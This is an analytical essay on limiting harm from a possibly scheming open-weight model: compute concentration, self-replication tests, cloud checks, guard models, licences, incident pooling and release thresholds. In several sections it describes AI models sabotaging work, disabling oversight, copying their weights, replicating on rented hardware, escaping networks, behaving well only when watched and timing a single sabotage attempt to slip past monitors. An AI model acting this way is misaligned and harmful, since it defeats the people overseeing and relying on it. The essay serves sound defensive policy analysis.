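According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Its *Who owns the world’s compute?* attributes about a quarter of all compute sold since 2022 to Google alone. Since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

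Ownership is highly concentrated, though well short of 95 per cent. However, the user of a chip, rather than its owner, usually decides what a copy may do. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that they rent it from cloud companies, which also rent to many other customers and offer open-weight models on their own platforms. A chip in a Microsoft data centre may therefore be running an uncontrolled copy of a published model for a customer about whom Microsoft knows only the account details.

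Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre processor. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million, for a total of about 6.1 million. These estimates are very uncertain, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Working back from another Epoch estimate gives a world total of roughly 22 million, so the companies with the most experience of running frontier AI used little more than a quarter of the world's supply.

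A world total of that size also makes the ten million copies more plausible. Sixteen B200 processors, enough to run Kimi K3, are equivalent to about 40 H100s, so the world's stock could run around 550,000 installations. If each installation worked on 18 tasks at once, that would make about 10 million copies.

Epoch AI has observed that the leading laboratories' compute has been growing faster than the world's, so their share may be much larger within a few years. If the laboratories are careful, this trend would strengthen Greenblatt's argument.

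The totals have gaps, most of which make compute look more concentrated than it is. A significant minority of compute belongs to owners whom Epoch AI can only label "Other". The ownership figures for China leave out smuggled chips. The ownership data also draws on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which counts only dedicated AI chips from five designers and so excludes gaming cards.

### How quickly the requirement falls

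Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. People who have the published weights do not need to repeat the training, but the falling requirement makes it easier for a small group to train a stronger successor. It also makes distillation easier, which means using the published model to teach a smaller one that runs on less hardware. In an early example of distillation, researchers kept 97 per cent of a language model's abilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the original compute.

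Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls differ by a factor of more than 20, partly because they measure different things. The best-known one, by Ho and others, covers pretraining from 2012 to 2023 and finds a roughly threefold fall each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025 and includes later stages of training. For each level of ability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median of those lines gives a 16-fold fall each year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement gives 60-fold. MIRI advocates a halt to advanced AI development, and a high figure supports that case, but the post's forecast for the following year is only 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

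An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter estimates that training efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". It also discusses an experimental study that attributes only a 2.2-fold annual gain to improvements in the models' design and training methods. The table shows how long it would take, at each estimated rate, for a training run to need a thousandth of the compute.

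| Estimate | Annual fall in training compute | Time for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental study of design and training methods | 2.2-fold | 8.6 years |
| Ho and others, pretraining only | 3-fold | 6.3 years |
| Epoch AI newsletter, all training | 10-fold | 3.0 years |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 2.5 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 1.7 years |

The higher figures probably exaggerate how much a small group gains. They depend on benchmark scores, which developers can optimise for. In the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one reader thought a 16-fold to 26-fold fall was reasonable for the cost of achieving a benchmark score but too high for progress in algorithms. Much of the gain may also come from better training data, on which developers spend billions of dollars. A group without that data could not train as cheaply.

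Some improvements also help large developers more than small ones. In the experimental study, switching from an older design to the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 for tiny models and by a factor of 26 at 30 times as much compute. The study extrapolated a long way from very small models, so its results are suggestive at best. If the pattern holds at full scale, developers with large clusters keep more of their advantage than the annual averages imply.

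Even at the threefold estimate, a limit that holds in the year of release would be much weaker five years later. A training run that needed 100,000 processors in the first year would need about 400 by then (100,000 ÷ 3^5 ≈ 412).

### Could a small group start an intelligence explosion?

Whether AI research by AIs can sustain itself depends largely on how much progress each round of research makes possible in the next. Researchers summarise this as the returns to software research, or r. In a simplified model, each doubling of research effort produces r doublings in the efficiency of AI software, and the more efficient AIs then supply the effort for the next round. If r is 1.2, successive rounds bring 1.2, 1.44 and 1.73 doublings, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, they bring 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51, and progress dies out.

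Existing estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and the Epoch essay describes two reasons to revise them in opposite directions. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson have argued that the estimates assume software progress of only about threefold a year, and a higher rate would make an explosion more likely. But if the most valuable discoveries work only at large scale, AIs would need a great deal of hardware to find and test them. A University of Chicago team writing for Epoch AI reviewed past research, ran some small tests and concluded that the largest advances in algorithms had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. A future AI researcher may still find ways to learn more from small experiments.

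Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes the main argument against Greenblatt's hope. If software improvements alone can keep the loop going, AI could become extremely powerful very quickly without new hardware, and a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion.

Greenblatt hoped only for delay, and the amount of hardware still affects how fast a group can start. Suppose the careful holders of 95 per cent of compute would need one month to make a certain advance, and a rogue group has 0.1 per cent, or 1/950 as much. If research speed is proportional to compute, the group would need 950 months, or about 79 years. But extra researchers often get in one another's way, so speed may rise only with the square root of compute, and the group would then need about 31 months. If it somehow assembled the whole remaining 5 per cent, it would need 19 months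 under the proportional rule and a little over four under the square-root rule.

How long a shortage of compute delays a small group therefore depends on how well research can be divided among many workers, which nobody has measured for AIs. The comparison also assumes that the careful holders of most compute keep their discoveries secret. If they publish their methods or somebody steals them, the small group can skip most of the work. Because the careful holders can reach the same advance first, the delay gives society time only if they also slow down or use what they learn to prepare for the small group to catch up.

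### AIs that obtain their own hardware

If a scheming copy could acquire money and hardware, it could run more copies of itself than its operator's compute allows. The number of uncontrolled copies would then no longer depend on how many people chose to be careless.

Running Kimi K3 continuously through a hosting provider would cost roughly $100 a day. A copy that earned $200 a day, through legitimate work or fraud, could cover its own cost and that of a second copy. If such earnings let the number of copies double every month, one copy would become 10,000 in a little over 13 months and 500,000 in about 19. In the earlier illustration, 500,000 copies would fill all the hardware that careful operators don't control, and the copies could then expand only by renting or breaking into those operators' hardware.

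*RepliBench*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in 2025, tested the separate skills an AI model would need to replicate itself. Its tasks covered obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out of a protected system, installing the model on new hardware and keeping it running. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded at least half the time on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. The models could set up rented cloud machines, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running reliably. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves, though they were improving rapidly.

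Those models are now old, so the result is better read as a minimum. Since then, Kimi K3 has broken through a simulated company network, and OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face. These cases show that AIs can now perform harder versions of some of the same steps, although in both cases no AI set up an independent, self-financing copy of itself.

An open-weight model could copy itself by downloading its published weights, whereas a closed model would first have to steal its weights from a developer that guards them. The open-weight model's main remaining obstacle is finding hardware to run on, so the behaviour of companies that rent out hardware is especially important.

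### Ways to keep the limit

#### Customer checks

A cloud company can ask customers who they are, how they pay and why they need large amounts of compute, much as a bank checks people before opening an account. It can refuse those who give no credible answers. Such checks would probably work better against a rogue AI, which has no legal identity, than against a person with no criminal record who is planning a crime. An AI could still get around the checks with the help of a willing or deceived person.

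Checks have to work for very large numbers of customers, and companies are not always ready for that. In June 2026, the American government required a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Cloud companies could reduce the burden by checking only customers who rent more than a certain amount of computing power. But a threshold high enough to exempt ordinary businesses might also exempt someone who rents a single server, which is enough to run one copy of a very capable model.

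#### Monitoring large clusters

Large clusters are hard to hide because they need big buildings and a lot of electricity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute at 86 sites, even though Epoch has no power to inspect anything. A government that could demand records from chip makers and electricity companies should be able to find much more.

Knowing where a cluster is doesn't reveal what it is running. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could examine the code on site and report only whether the operator is keeping to agreed limits, which would protect commercial and military secrets. They call this speculative. A group could also try to avoid attention by spreading its work over many small sites, and MIRI published a study in April 2026 on whether secret training of this kind could undermine international restrictions on AI.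 Monitoring is therefore most useful against an intelligence explosion that needs a lot of hardware in one place, and it offers almost no protection against a few copies of a model helping to plan an attack.

#### Chip security and export limits

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. Officials would track each shipment, keep inventories, share warnings with allies and confirm that owners destroy obsolete chips. An update to a chip's built-in software could let it report its location. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this technical step manageable and see enforcement and coordination between countries as the hard part.

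The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had nevertheless brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute and only about 3 per cent of the world's, but it would be enough for some 16,500 installations of Kimi K3.

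Most of the buyers were presumably companies with ordinary commercial aims, so not all of these chips are held by dangerous users. Export limits restrict buyers by country, but Greenblatt's argument requires restricting them by how carefully they run their AIs. Tencent and Moonshot have both reduced the hacking ability of their models, and an American company that runs an agent without supervision may be the greater danger. The rules also generally allow Chinese customers to rent the same chips in data centres abroad, with some restrictions on who can rent them and for what purpose.

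### Stolen, rented and household hardware

The smuggling figures suggest that a determined group can obtain one server's worth of chips under almost any export controls. One Chinese dealer told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and one case in Epoch's count involved a college student who handled six. Epoch's central assumption is that journalists and authorities detect a quarter of what smugglers divert. It based that rate partly on studies of tax evasion, since nobody can observe it directly.

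Running thousands of copies is harder. It requires buying or renting hardware repeatedly, paying for electricity and keeping everything running for months, and each purchase is another chance for somebody to notice. Smuggling and theft therefore weaken the hope of keeping the absolute number of bad actions small more than they weaken the hope of a favourable ratio.

Consumer hardware could also worsen the ratio. In the illustration, suppose a smaller version of the model appears and 10 million gaming computers can each run one copy. The world's total would double to 20 million, and even if nothing changed in the data centres, 10.5 million copies, or 52.5 per cent, would not be run by careful operators. Most of those gaming computers would be idle or running games, and their copies would be slower and less capable. But no customer check or chip register could cover them without intruding on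 millions of households. At the pace Epoch AI measured for gaming cards in 2025, a version that runs on these computers could appear within about a year of the first dangerous model.

### When a large holder is careless or hostile

The argument assumes that the handful of organisations with the most compute will be careful. Google's share of compute is about a quarter. If one company that large stopped taking precautions, the uncontrolled share in the illustration would rise from 5 to 30 per cent, or 3 million copies, more than all the smugglers and hobbyists could plausibly add from data-centre hardware. Size doesn't guarantee control either, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to one of the world's largest users of compute.

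Spreading compute over more organisations makes it more likely that at least one will be careless, but reduces the amount of compute each one controls. Suppose that each holder has an independent 5 per cent chance of becoming careless in a given year. With five equal holders, there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one does, and each controls a fifth of the world's compute. With twenty, the chance is 64 per cent, but each controls only a twentieth. The expected share of compute under careless control is 5 per cent in both cases. Twenty holders are safer for harms that depend on the ratio of careless to careful compute, because careful holders will almost certainly still have the majority. Five are safer if a few carelessly run copies are enough to cause a catastrophe.

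A government can also hold a large share of computing power, and it may want to use it for actions that others would call arbitrarily bad. None of the measures described here would restrain a government that applies them itself. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that aims at dominance. Such threats depend on rivals having comparable means, which they would lack if computing power were very concentrated.

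Concentrating compute could itself also be a catastrophe. In a world with transformatively powerful AI, whoever held 99.9 per cent of the compute would have an unmatched workforce and could use it to take power from everyone else. Some opponents of chip export controls object for this reason, warning that the controls would concentrate power and make a single world government possible. Hendrycks and colleagues reject these opponents' policy of selling chips to anyone who can pay, but also argue against a monopoly. They think a single project that sought one would alarm its rivals and could lead to sabotage or war.

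Greenblatt wrote of a "smaller number of reasonable actors", which leaves room for several companies and countries that can check one another. That is a sensible compromise, but it limits how far computing power can be concentrated in practice. Putting 99.9 per cent of it in these actors' hands, which would leave only 10,000 uncontrolled copies, would probably require surveillance or a monopoly that many people would consider as dangerous as the copies. A distribution closer to the present one is easier to defend, but it would leave hundreds of thousands of uncontrolled copies.

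## What careful operators can do with a released model

Even if careful companies held nearly all the world's computing power, they could not stop others from running the same model without adequate precautions, but they could reduce the danger. Greenblatt lists three remaining options: using well-controlled copies for defence, making good precautions easy for others to adopt, and working together to find out whether the model is scheming.

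### Dangerous work under supervision

Some of the work people most want from a transformatively powerful AI would also give a scheming AI its best opportunities to do harm. An AI that searches a power company's software for flaws learns how to attack the company, and one that fixes them could hide a new flaw in its fixes. Greenblatt argued that an operator who controls the AI can still give it such work.

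A software company could keep the model offline, have a weaker but more trusted AI check each fix the model proposes, and let only the company's engineers install the fixes. These precautions make sabotage harder and give the company a chance of noticing it.

If the checks have a 20 per cent chance of catching each sabotage attempt, independently of the others, a model that makes ten attempts has about an 11 per cent chance of escaping notice (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11). The checks are therefore useful against frequent, minor sabotage, but much less so against a model that waits and makes a single attempt when the stakes are highest, because that attempt has an 80 per cent chance of going undetected. Where one hidden flaw could be disastrous, the company would need far better checks or would have to avoid using the model for that work.

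A company that downloads a model's weights doesn't have to retest its precautions whenever the developer changes the model, as it would with a closed model, because its copy stays the same until the company alters it. But it loses the developer's monitoring and has to do all of it alone. Controlled use is therefore realistic mainly for large companies, well-funded laboratories and governments. It limits the harm their own copies can do but has no direct effect on anyone else's.

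### When only the strongest operators take care

The indirect effect on other people's copies could matter more. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, an online essay from early 2025, complains that safety researchers pay too little attention to operators who take no precautions. A researcher who develops techniques for reducing the risk from misaligned AI replied in the discussion that such techniques are, almost by definition, for developers who want to reduce it. But the researcher thought the world is better off if some developers, preferably the more powerful ones, have controlled or aligned AIs, even while others run misaligned AIs without safeguards. The controlled AIs can defend against attacks by the misaligned ones and compete with them for resources and in research.

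This argument for control is sensible and modest, since it claims only that partial control is better than none. How much better depends on how much "more powerful" the careful side is. Publication gives both sides the same model, so the careful side needs some other advantage, such as more hardware or better closed models. It may well have both, since a few companies own most computing power and closed models lead open ones by several months.

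Control reduces the advantage careful operators get from running more copies of the model. If they have 19 times as many copies as everyone else, but checking halves the useful work each copy does, their real advantage is 9.5 to 1. Checking also becomes harder as the model grows more capable relative to the people and weaker AI that supervise it. And even a large advantage does little to prevent harm that takes only one successful attempt.

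The argument also assumes that powerful operators will defend other people. A technology company has a strong reason to use its AI to secure its own products, which also protects its customers. It has much less reason to repair an old control system at a water company that isn't a customer. Somebody would have to pay for that work, and the water company would have to give a potentially scheming AI access to its equipment, or at least use the AI's output on it.

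### Tools that come with the weights

Most operators can't design a control system, but many would use one that came with the model. Some developers already publish guard models alongside their main models to screen requests and answers for harmful content. Casper and colleagues give Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and Nvidia's NemoGuard as examples.

Guard models are designed mainly to catch misuse. A scheming agent might copy files it had no reason to open without ever writing a harmful sentence. To catch that, an operator needs software that monitors the agent's actions as well as its text. A simple package could start every agent with almost no permissions, require a person's approval before granting more, and keep a log that the agent cannot alter.

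Safe defaults could prevent many careless deployments. In the earlier example, a thousand of the 100,000 scheming copies had unsupervised access to something important. If safe defaults prevented nine in ten of those deployments, a hundred would remain. The defaults would not stop malicious operators, who would not use them.

Even well-meaning operators may switch off safety tools that annoy them. Someone who has to approve every step will soon approve them without reading, so a package that requires approval rarely, and only for serious actions, could work better than a stricter one. If thousands of operators adopt the same monitor, a scheming model that can get past it in one place can probably get past it everywhere, since the copies share the same weights. Large operators with their own checks are a useful backup.

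### What hosts can enforce

A host that runs the model for its customers can make these tools compulsory, since customers cannot switch them off without leaving. Tse and colleagues argue that the main places left for customer checks and monitoring after a release are distribution platforms and businesses that deploy models.

A platform that only distributes files has less power, because its influence ends with the download.

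Platforms sometimes enforce the terms of a licence. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed models related to China's leader, Xi Jinping, in 2022 and 2023. Staff removed a fine-tuned "Xi singing" model because people were using it for political purposes, which broke a licence term on one of the components used to make it. So a platform can apply an original developer's terms to somebody else's modified version, at least when its staff can trace the connection. Some people would not want platforms to have more of this power, because a company that can remove dangerous models can also remove ones that merely embarrass a government.

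### How long restrictions on use last

A developer could use the licence to restrict how people use its model, for example by forbidding anyone to run it as an agent without monitoring. Such restrictions on use are already fairly common. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 17.8 per cent of models have custom licences with use restrictions and that another 3.4 per cent, Google's Gemma models, have a separate use policy. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), licences with use policies account for a growing share of downloads, taken mostly from licences that allow any use.

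It is unclear whether a court would uphold these terms. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that such licences rest on copyright, and it is uncertain whether copyright covers a model's weights. The paper predicts that private companies will comply anyway to avoid legal risk. A control clause would therefore probably influence established businesses, though many of them would take some precautions without it, and it would probably have little effect on anonymous users.

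The clause also has to survive when people modify the model and publish the result. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often this happens. They collected data on 2.14 million models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified about a million links between a model and one derived from it by fine-tuning, merging, compression or a similar change. They then traced 1,916 original models that carried ethical restrictions to 133,812 descendants, up to ten steps away. They used a program to classify the licences. In a test on 200 licences that a person and an AI had also labelled, the program found 91 per cent of those with restrictions, and 96 per cent of the licences it flagged had them.

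Public evidence of the restrictions halved every 1.31 steps. At that rate, only about a fifth of models would still show it after three steps. Xu and colleagues also measured how often an outsider could tell from public information whether any restrictions applied. This was possible for 38 per cent of models after one step, 26 per cent after six and 9 per cent after seven, though the share sometimes rose above half between the second and fourth steps.

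Some people neglect to fill in the licence field when they upload a modified model. Others replace the original licence with a looser one. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that some models released under a non-commercial licence had modified versions under the MIT licence, which lets people sell the software. Either way, the modified model keeps most of the original's abilities.

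Long chains of modification are a smaller problem than the first round, because few people use the models at the end of them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* attributes only 7 per cent of downloads to models two or more rounds of modification from the original. After just one round, nearly two-thirds of models already lack clear terms.

Xu and colleagues' comparison of the models with Python software packages suggests that the loss is avoidable. They started from packages with strict licences and found that average strictness, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 1 to 0.42 after two steps but then mostly levelled off. Python packages list their dependencies in a machine-readable form, so the connection stays visible, whereas model makers have to restate it by hand.

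A platform could require something similar. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, a rule that models inherit their parents' restrictions achieved nothing unless the platform enforced it on more than half of the models with missing licences. Many of these models had no ancestor with clear terms, so there was nothing to inherit. A rule that every model must declare its terms, with restrictions as the default, worked better. When the platform enforced it on three-quarters of those models, most models became impossible to check after an average of about 20 steps instead of seven, although individual simulations varied widely.

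That default sets a model's status without establishing what its original developer wanted, which might annoy developers who intended no restrictions. The study also measures only whether terms are publicly visible, not whether people follow them, and terms can remain binding after their record disappears. For control, the record of which models descend from which may be the more valuable part of such a rule, since hosts would need it to recall a model.

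### Legal duties

A law could require controls instead of leaving them to licences. For example, a regulator might require organisations to keep logs of what their agents do and have a person approve certain actions. The law would work best on organisations that regulators can easily find, such as cloud companies, banks and hospitals. These are also the most likely to connect an AI to something important, so the law could prevent many of the worst careless deployments without monitoring private individuals.

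European rules already pass some responsibility to companies that modify a model. Under guidance that Tse and colleagues describe, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its legal provider if the changes significantly alter what the model can do or the risk it poses. But the EU's voluntary Code of Practice relies mainly on safeguards and documentation before release, according to *Beyond the Binary*, because open models are so difficult to monitor afterwards.

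*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes making commercial distributors of open models liable for foreseeable harms, as the EU's revised product liability law does for software. A host that might have to pay for the damage would have good reason to insist on monitoring and could choose the cheapest method that works. However, a victim would have to show which model caused the harm and where it ran, which is hard if nobody kept logs. This liability would also not cover people who share weights for free.

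American policy has been more lenient towards open models. The federal government's AI risk review appears to exclude them, partly because of a campaign by Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. A government could still impose a duty on the businesses that run open models without reviewing the models themselves, but the same companies would probably oppose it if it made open models more expensive to use. Rules in one country would also leave hosts elsewhere free to offer the model without any controls.

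### Pooling evidence of scheming

One operator who sees the model do something suspicious learns very little. If the model disabled a monitor, for example, it may have been scheming or it may have misunderstood an instruction. Many operators can learn more by pooling their observations, if a scheming model would cause such incidents more often than an honest but clumsy one.

Operators can get better evidence of whether a model is scheming by pooling their incident records. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the model is scheming, and that each year a scheming model would cause a suspicious incident for one operator in 1,000, compared with one in 2,000 for an honest model. A single operator who sees an incident should raise the estimate from 10 to about 18 per cent. If 10,000 operators pool their records for a year, they should expect ten incidents from a scheming model and five from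 an honest one. If they record ten, that result is e^−5 × 2^10 ≈ 6.9 times as likely if the model is scheming, which raises the estimate from 10 to about 43 per cent. Twenty incidents among 20,000 operators would raise it from 10 to about 84 per cent.

The calculation requires a count of operators and trust that they will report what they see. When weights are public, nobody has that count, and careless operators may not notice anything to report. A scheming model that behaves well wherever somebody is watching might also cause no more visible incidents than an honest one, in which case even a million reports would not help distinguish the two.

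Incident reports are therefore more useful as leads than as statistics, and public weights make those leads easier to investigate. If an operator saves the instructions, the tools and everything the model read before an incident, researchers elsewhere can recreate the situation with the same model. They can repeat it thousands of times, change one detail at a time, and look at the model's internal activity as it acts. With a closed model, outsiders usually need the developer's permission to examine internal activity, and the developer may withdraw that version before they finish.

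A shared reporting system that collected logs and settings could have corrected the first news stories about Kimi K3's escape much sooner. Such a system could build on the shared early warnings and incident response that Tse and colleagues recommend across the industry.

Researchers who have a model's weights may still not feel free to test them. Casper and colleagues note that some major developers of open models do not consistently promise legal protection to people who test their safeguards in good faith, and that some even use legal terms or technical obstacles to hinder such tests. A developer could remove the legal obstacle by adding a paragraph to its licence.

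#### What tests can establish

Tests can show that a model is able to scheme. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* describes an experiment from December 2024 in which researchers gave models a goal and put them in six situations where scheming would help them achieve it. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was one of five models that schemed. Models in the experiment introduced subtle mistakes into their work and tried to disable oversight and to copy what they took to be their own weights to another server.

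Those models are now old, and newer ones are presumably at least as capable of deception. But the researchers had supplied the goal and built situations that rewarded deception, so the experiment doesn't show that training had given any of the models a hidden aim, which is what matters most for a released model. Better evidence of a hidden aim would be a model that repeatedly sabotages realistic work when it has reason to think nobody is watching and no instruction explains the sabotage.

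Good behaviour is much harder to interpret than bad behaviour, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Examining a model's internals may eventually solve this, but researchers cannot yet reliably read its aims from its weights. Current methods could therefore provide convincing evidence that a model is scheming, but they could not rule it out.

A published copy of a model does not change after release, so it cannot have learned in training about a test invented later. This helps researchers, but the model could still read about the test if its operator lets it search the internet, which is a reason to run such tests offline.

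Researchers could also agree before a release on what would count as proof of scheming. If they wait until afterward, the developer and businesses that depend on the model will have a strong reason to dispute whatever evidence appears.

### If scheming is confirmed six months after release

Six months after a transformatively powerful model is released, several independent teams might show that it sabotages work when it seems unlikely to be caught. Greenblatt wrote only that people could then try "some countermeasures". The table lists the main ones.

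| Response | Who has to act | What it achieves | Who would ignore or miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public warning | Researchers, the developer, governments | Operators add controls or stop using the model | People who don't hear of it, don't believe it or can't afford to switch |
| Delisting | Distribution platforms | Fewer people obtain new copies | Anyone who already has a copy; platforms that refuse |
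| Host ban | Companies that run the model for others | Stops every copy on their machines | Private operators; hosts in countries that don't cooperate |
| Replacement model | The developer or a competitor | Gives users an easy way to switch | Operators who have built their systems around the old model |
| Removal from critical systems | Owners of those systems and their regulators | Takes away the most dangerous access | Owners who don't know that a supplier's product contains the model |

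A warning that a model is good at designing weapons helps malicious people choose what to download. A warning about scheming largely avoids this problem, because hardly anyone wants an AI that secretly works against its operator. Even a criminal gang has a selfish reason to pay attention to it.

A few people might run the model because it is dangerous. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* describes a 2023 case in which an anonymous developer set up an early AI agent called ChaosGPT and told it to "destroy humanity". It did no serious damage because it was weak. A much larger group would probably doubt the evidence that the model is dangerous, especially if it had worked well for them for six months, although a scheming model would have behaved the same way.

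#### Who should hear first

A model that reads the news might also learn from a public announcement that people have discovered its scheming and are about to shut it down, and many copies could react the same way at about the same time. Researchers could reduce this risk by telling large hosts and the owners of critical systems first, so that they can disconnect their copies before the news breaks. Computer security researchers similarly often warn a software company privately before they publish a flaw. But everybody else remains exposed during the delay, and a secret that hundreds of organisations share will probably leak, so the delay would have to be short.

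A platform could restrict downloads to people it has vetted. It should not delete every copy, because researchers would still need the weights to study what went wrong and to recognise similar models.

#### Finding a safe replacement

Six months after release, other models of similar ability may well exist, so many users could switch without losing much. But a replacement may have the same hidden aim if the developer built it on the same base model, or if a competitor trained it on the scheming model's answers.

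In a recall, hosts would also have to find modified versions of the model, which are suspect for the same reason. Casper and colleagues report that it takes little computing power to compare two models' weights and see whether one descends from the other. Mapping how all the models on a platform are related would take millions of comparisons, but a recall only requires comparing each suspect with the recalled model. The methods still work less well on merged models and on smaller models trained on the original's output. Casper and colleagues also examined reports on ten widely downloaded 2025 model families. They found no mention of any technique for tracing copies, though some developers may have used one without saying so.

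#### What would remain

If cooperating hosts shut down 60,000 of the 100,000 scheming copies in the earlier example and private operators retire another 15,000, a quarter of the copies remain. The danger probably falls by less than three-quarters, because people who ignore warnings also tend to be careless in other ways. If they were responsible for half of the original thousand dangerous deployments, 500 remain.

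Regulators could reduce that number further by concentrating on critical systems, where they often have the authority to order a model's removal. Some owners would first have to ask their suppliers which models their products use. If nothing else can do the job immediately, an owner could keep the model running for a while with minimal permissions and a person checking everything it does. This would be slower and less safe than switching it off, but better than an abrupt failure at a hospital.

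Switching the model off would also leave six months of its work in place. The model may have written software that now runs in thousands of companies, or contributed to safety research that people used to evaluate its successors. Operators who kept logs could identify that work and review the most important parts first. Without logs, they would have to check everything, replace it, or hope the model had not sabotaged it.

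## Deciding whether and when to release the weights

If researchers proved six months after a release that a model was scheming, warnings and bans might still leave half of its dangerous deployments running. Helm-Burger concluded in 2024 that people have to intervene before the weights are public. Much therefore depends on the decision to release. The developer has to judge, mostly from its own tests, what the model could do over the following years, whoever runs it. Governments have to decide whether to leave that judgement to the developer.

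### Why an open model needs a lower threshold

A risk threshold is the level of danger at which a developer stops or restricts a release. Tse and colleagues estimate that danger by considering four factors together.

| Dimension | What it covers | Closed model | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where the model runs and who oversees it | The developer sets limits for every customer | Anyone can run it anywhere, with or without oversight |
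| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm, including the model's own misalignment | The developer can screen users and ban some | Every kind of user gets access at once |
| Enabling capability | The abilities that make a particular harm possible | What the model can do with its safeguards in place | The most that a well-resourced team could get out of it |
| Societal resilience | How well society withstands harm and recovers from it | Defenders need the developer's permission to use the model | Defenders can run and adapt the model themselves |

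A release crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. Publishing the weights makes all three worse, so an open model crosses it at a lower level of ability than a closed one. Resilience can improve with time, so a model too dangerous to publish this year might be acceptable once more hospitals have replaced their old computers.

How much lower the open threshold should be depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work. Let H be the expected harm if everyone could use a model freely, and b the share of that harm that a closed developer's safeguards prevent. The expected harm from the closed model is (1 − b) × H. If b is 95 per cent, a closed model causes as much expected harm as an open one only when its H is 20 times as large. If H doubles with each generation of models, the open threshold is about 4.3 generations lower (log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3). If the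 safeguards prevent only half the harm, it is one generation lower. The open model's benefits to defenders would narrow the gap.

Safeguards trained into an open model shouldn't count for much in the decision to release it, since users can undo them. NIST (2026) gives this warning even about GLM-5.2, which may resist manipulative prompts better than other Chinese open models. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between protected and unprotected versions of a model widens as models get larger, so tests of the protected version become more misleading.

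Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer can publish a green model with ordinary precautions, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one. They ask for an overall judgement across the four dimensions rather than giving a formula for combining them. That is probably unavoidable with the present evidence, but a company that wants to publish can easily reach the judgement that suits it. Z.AI also helped write the rules that it will apply to its own models.

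### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tested how dangerous others could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing requests and to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. Because they used OpenAI's own best training methods, few real attackers could have done better at the time.

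They compared the result with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. In biology they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse, to represent what an attacker might get by evading a closed model's safeguards. They wanted to know whether gpt-oss could reach the level OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 below that level.

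In biology, the modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the others. On four tests by SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for this.

In cybersecurity it never beat o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The extra training barely helped. Most failures came from weaknesses that would have spoiled any long task, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Cyber ability may therefore improve as developers make their models better agents in general, even if nobody trains them to hack. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step simulated attack.

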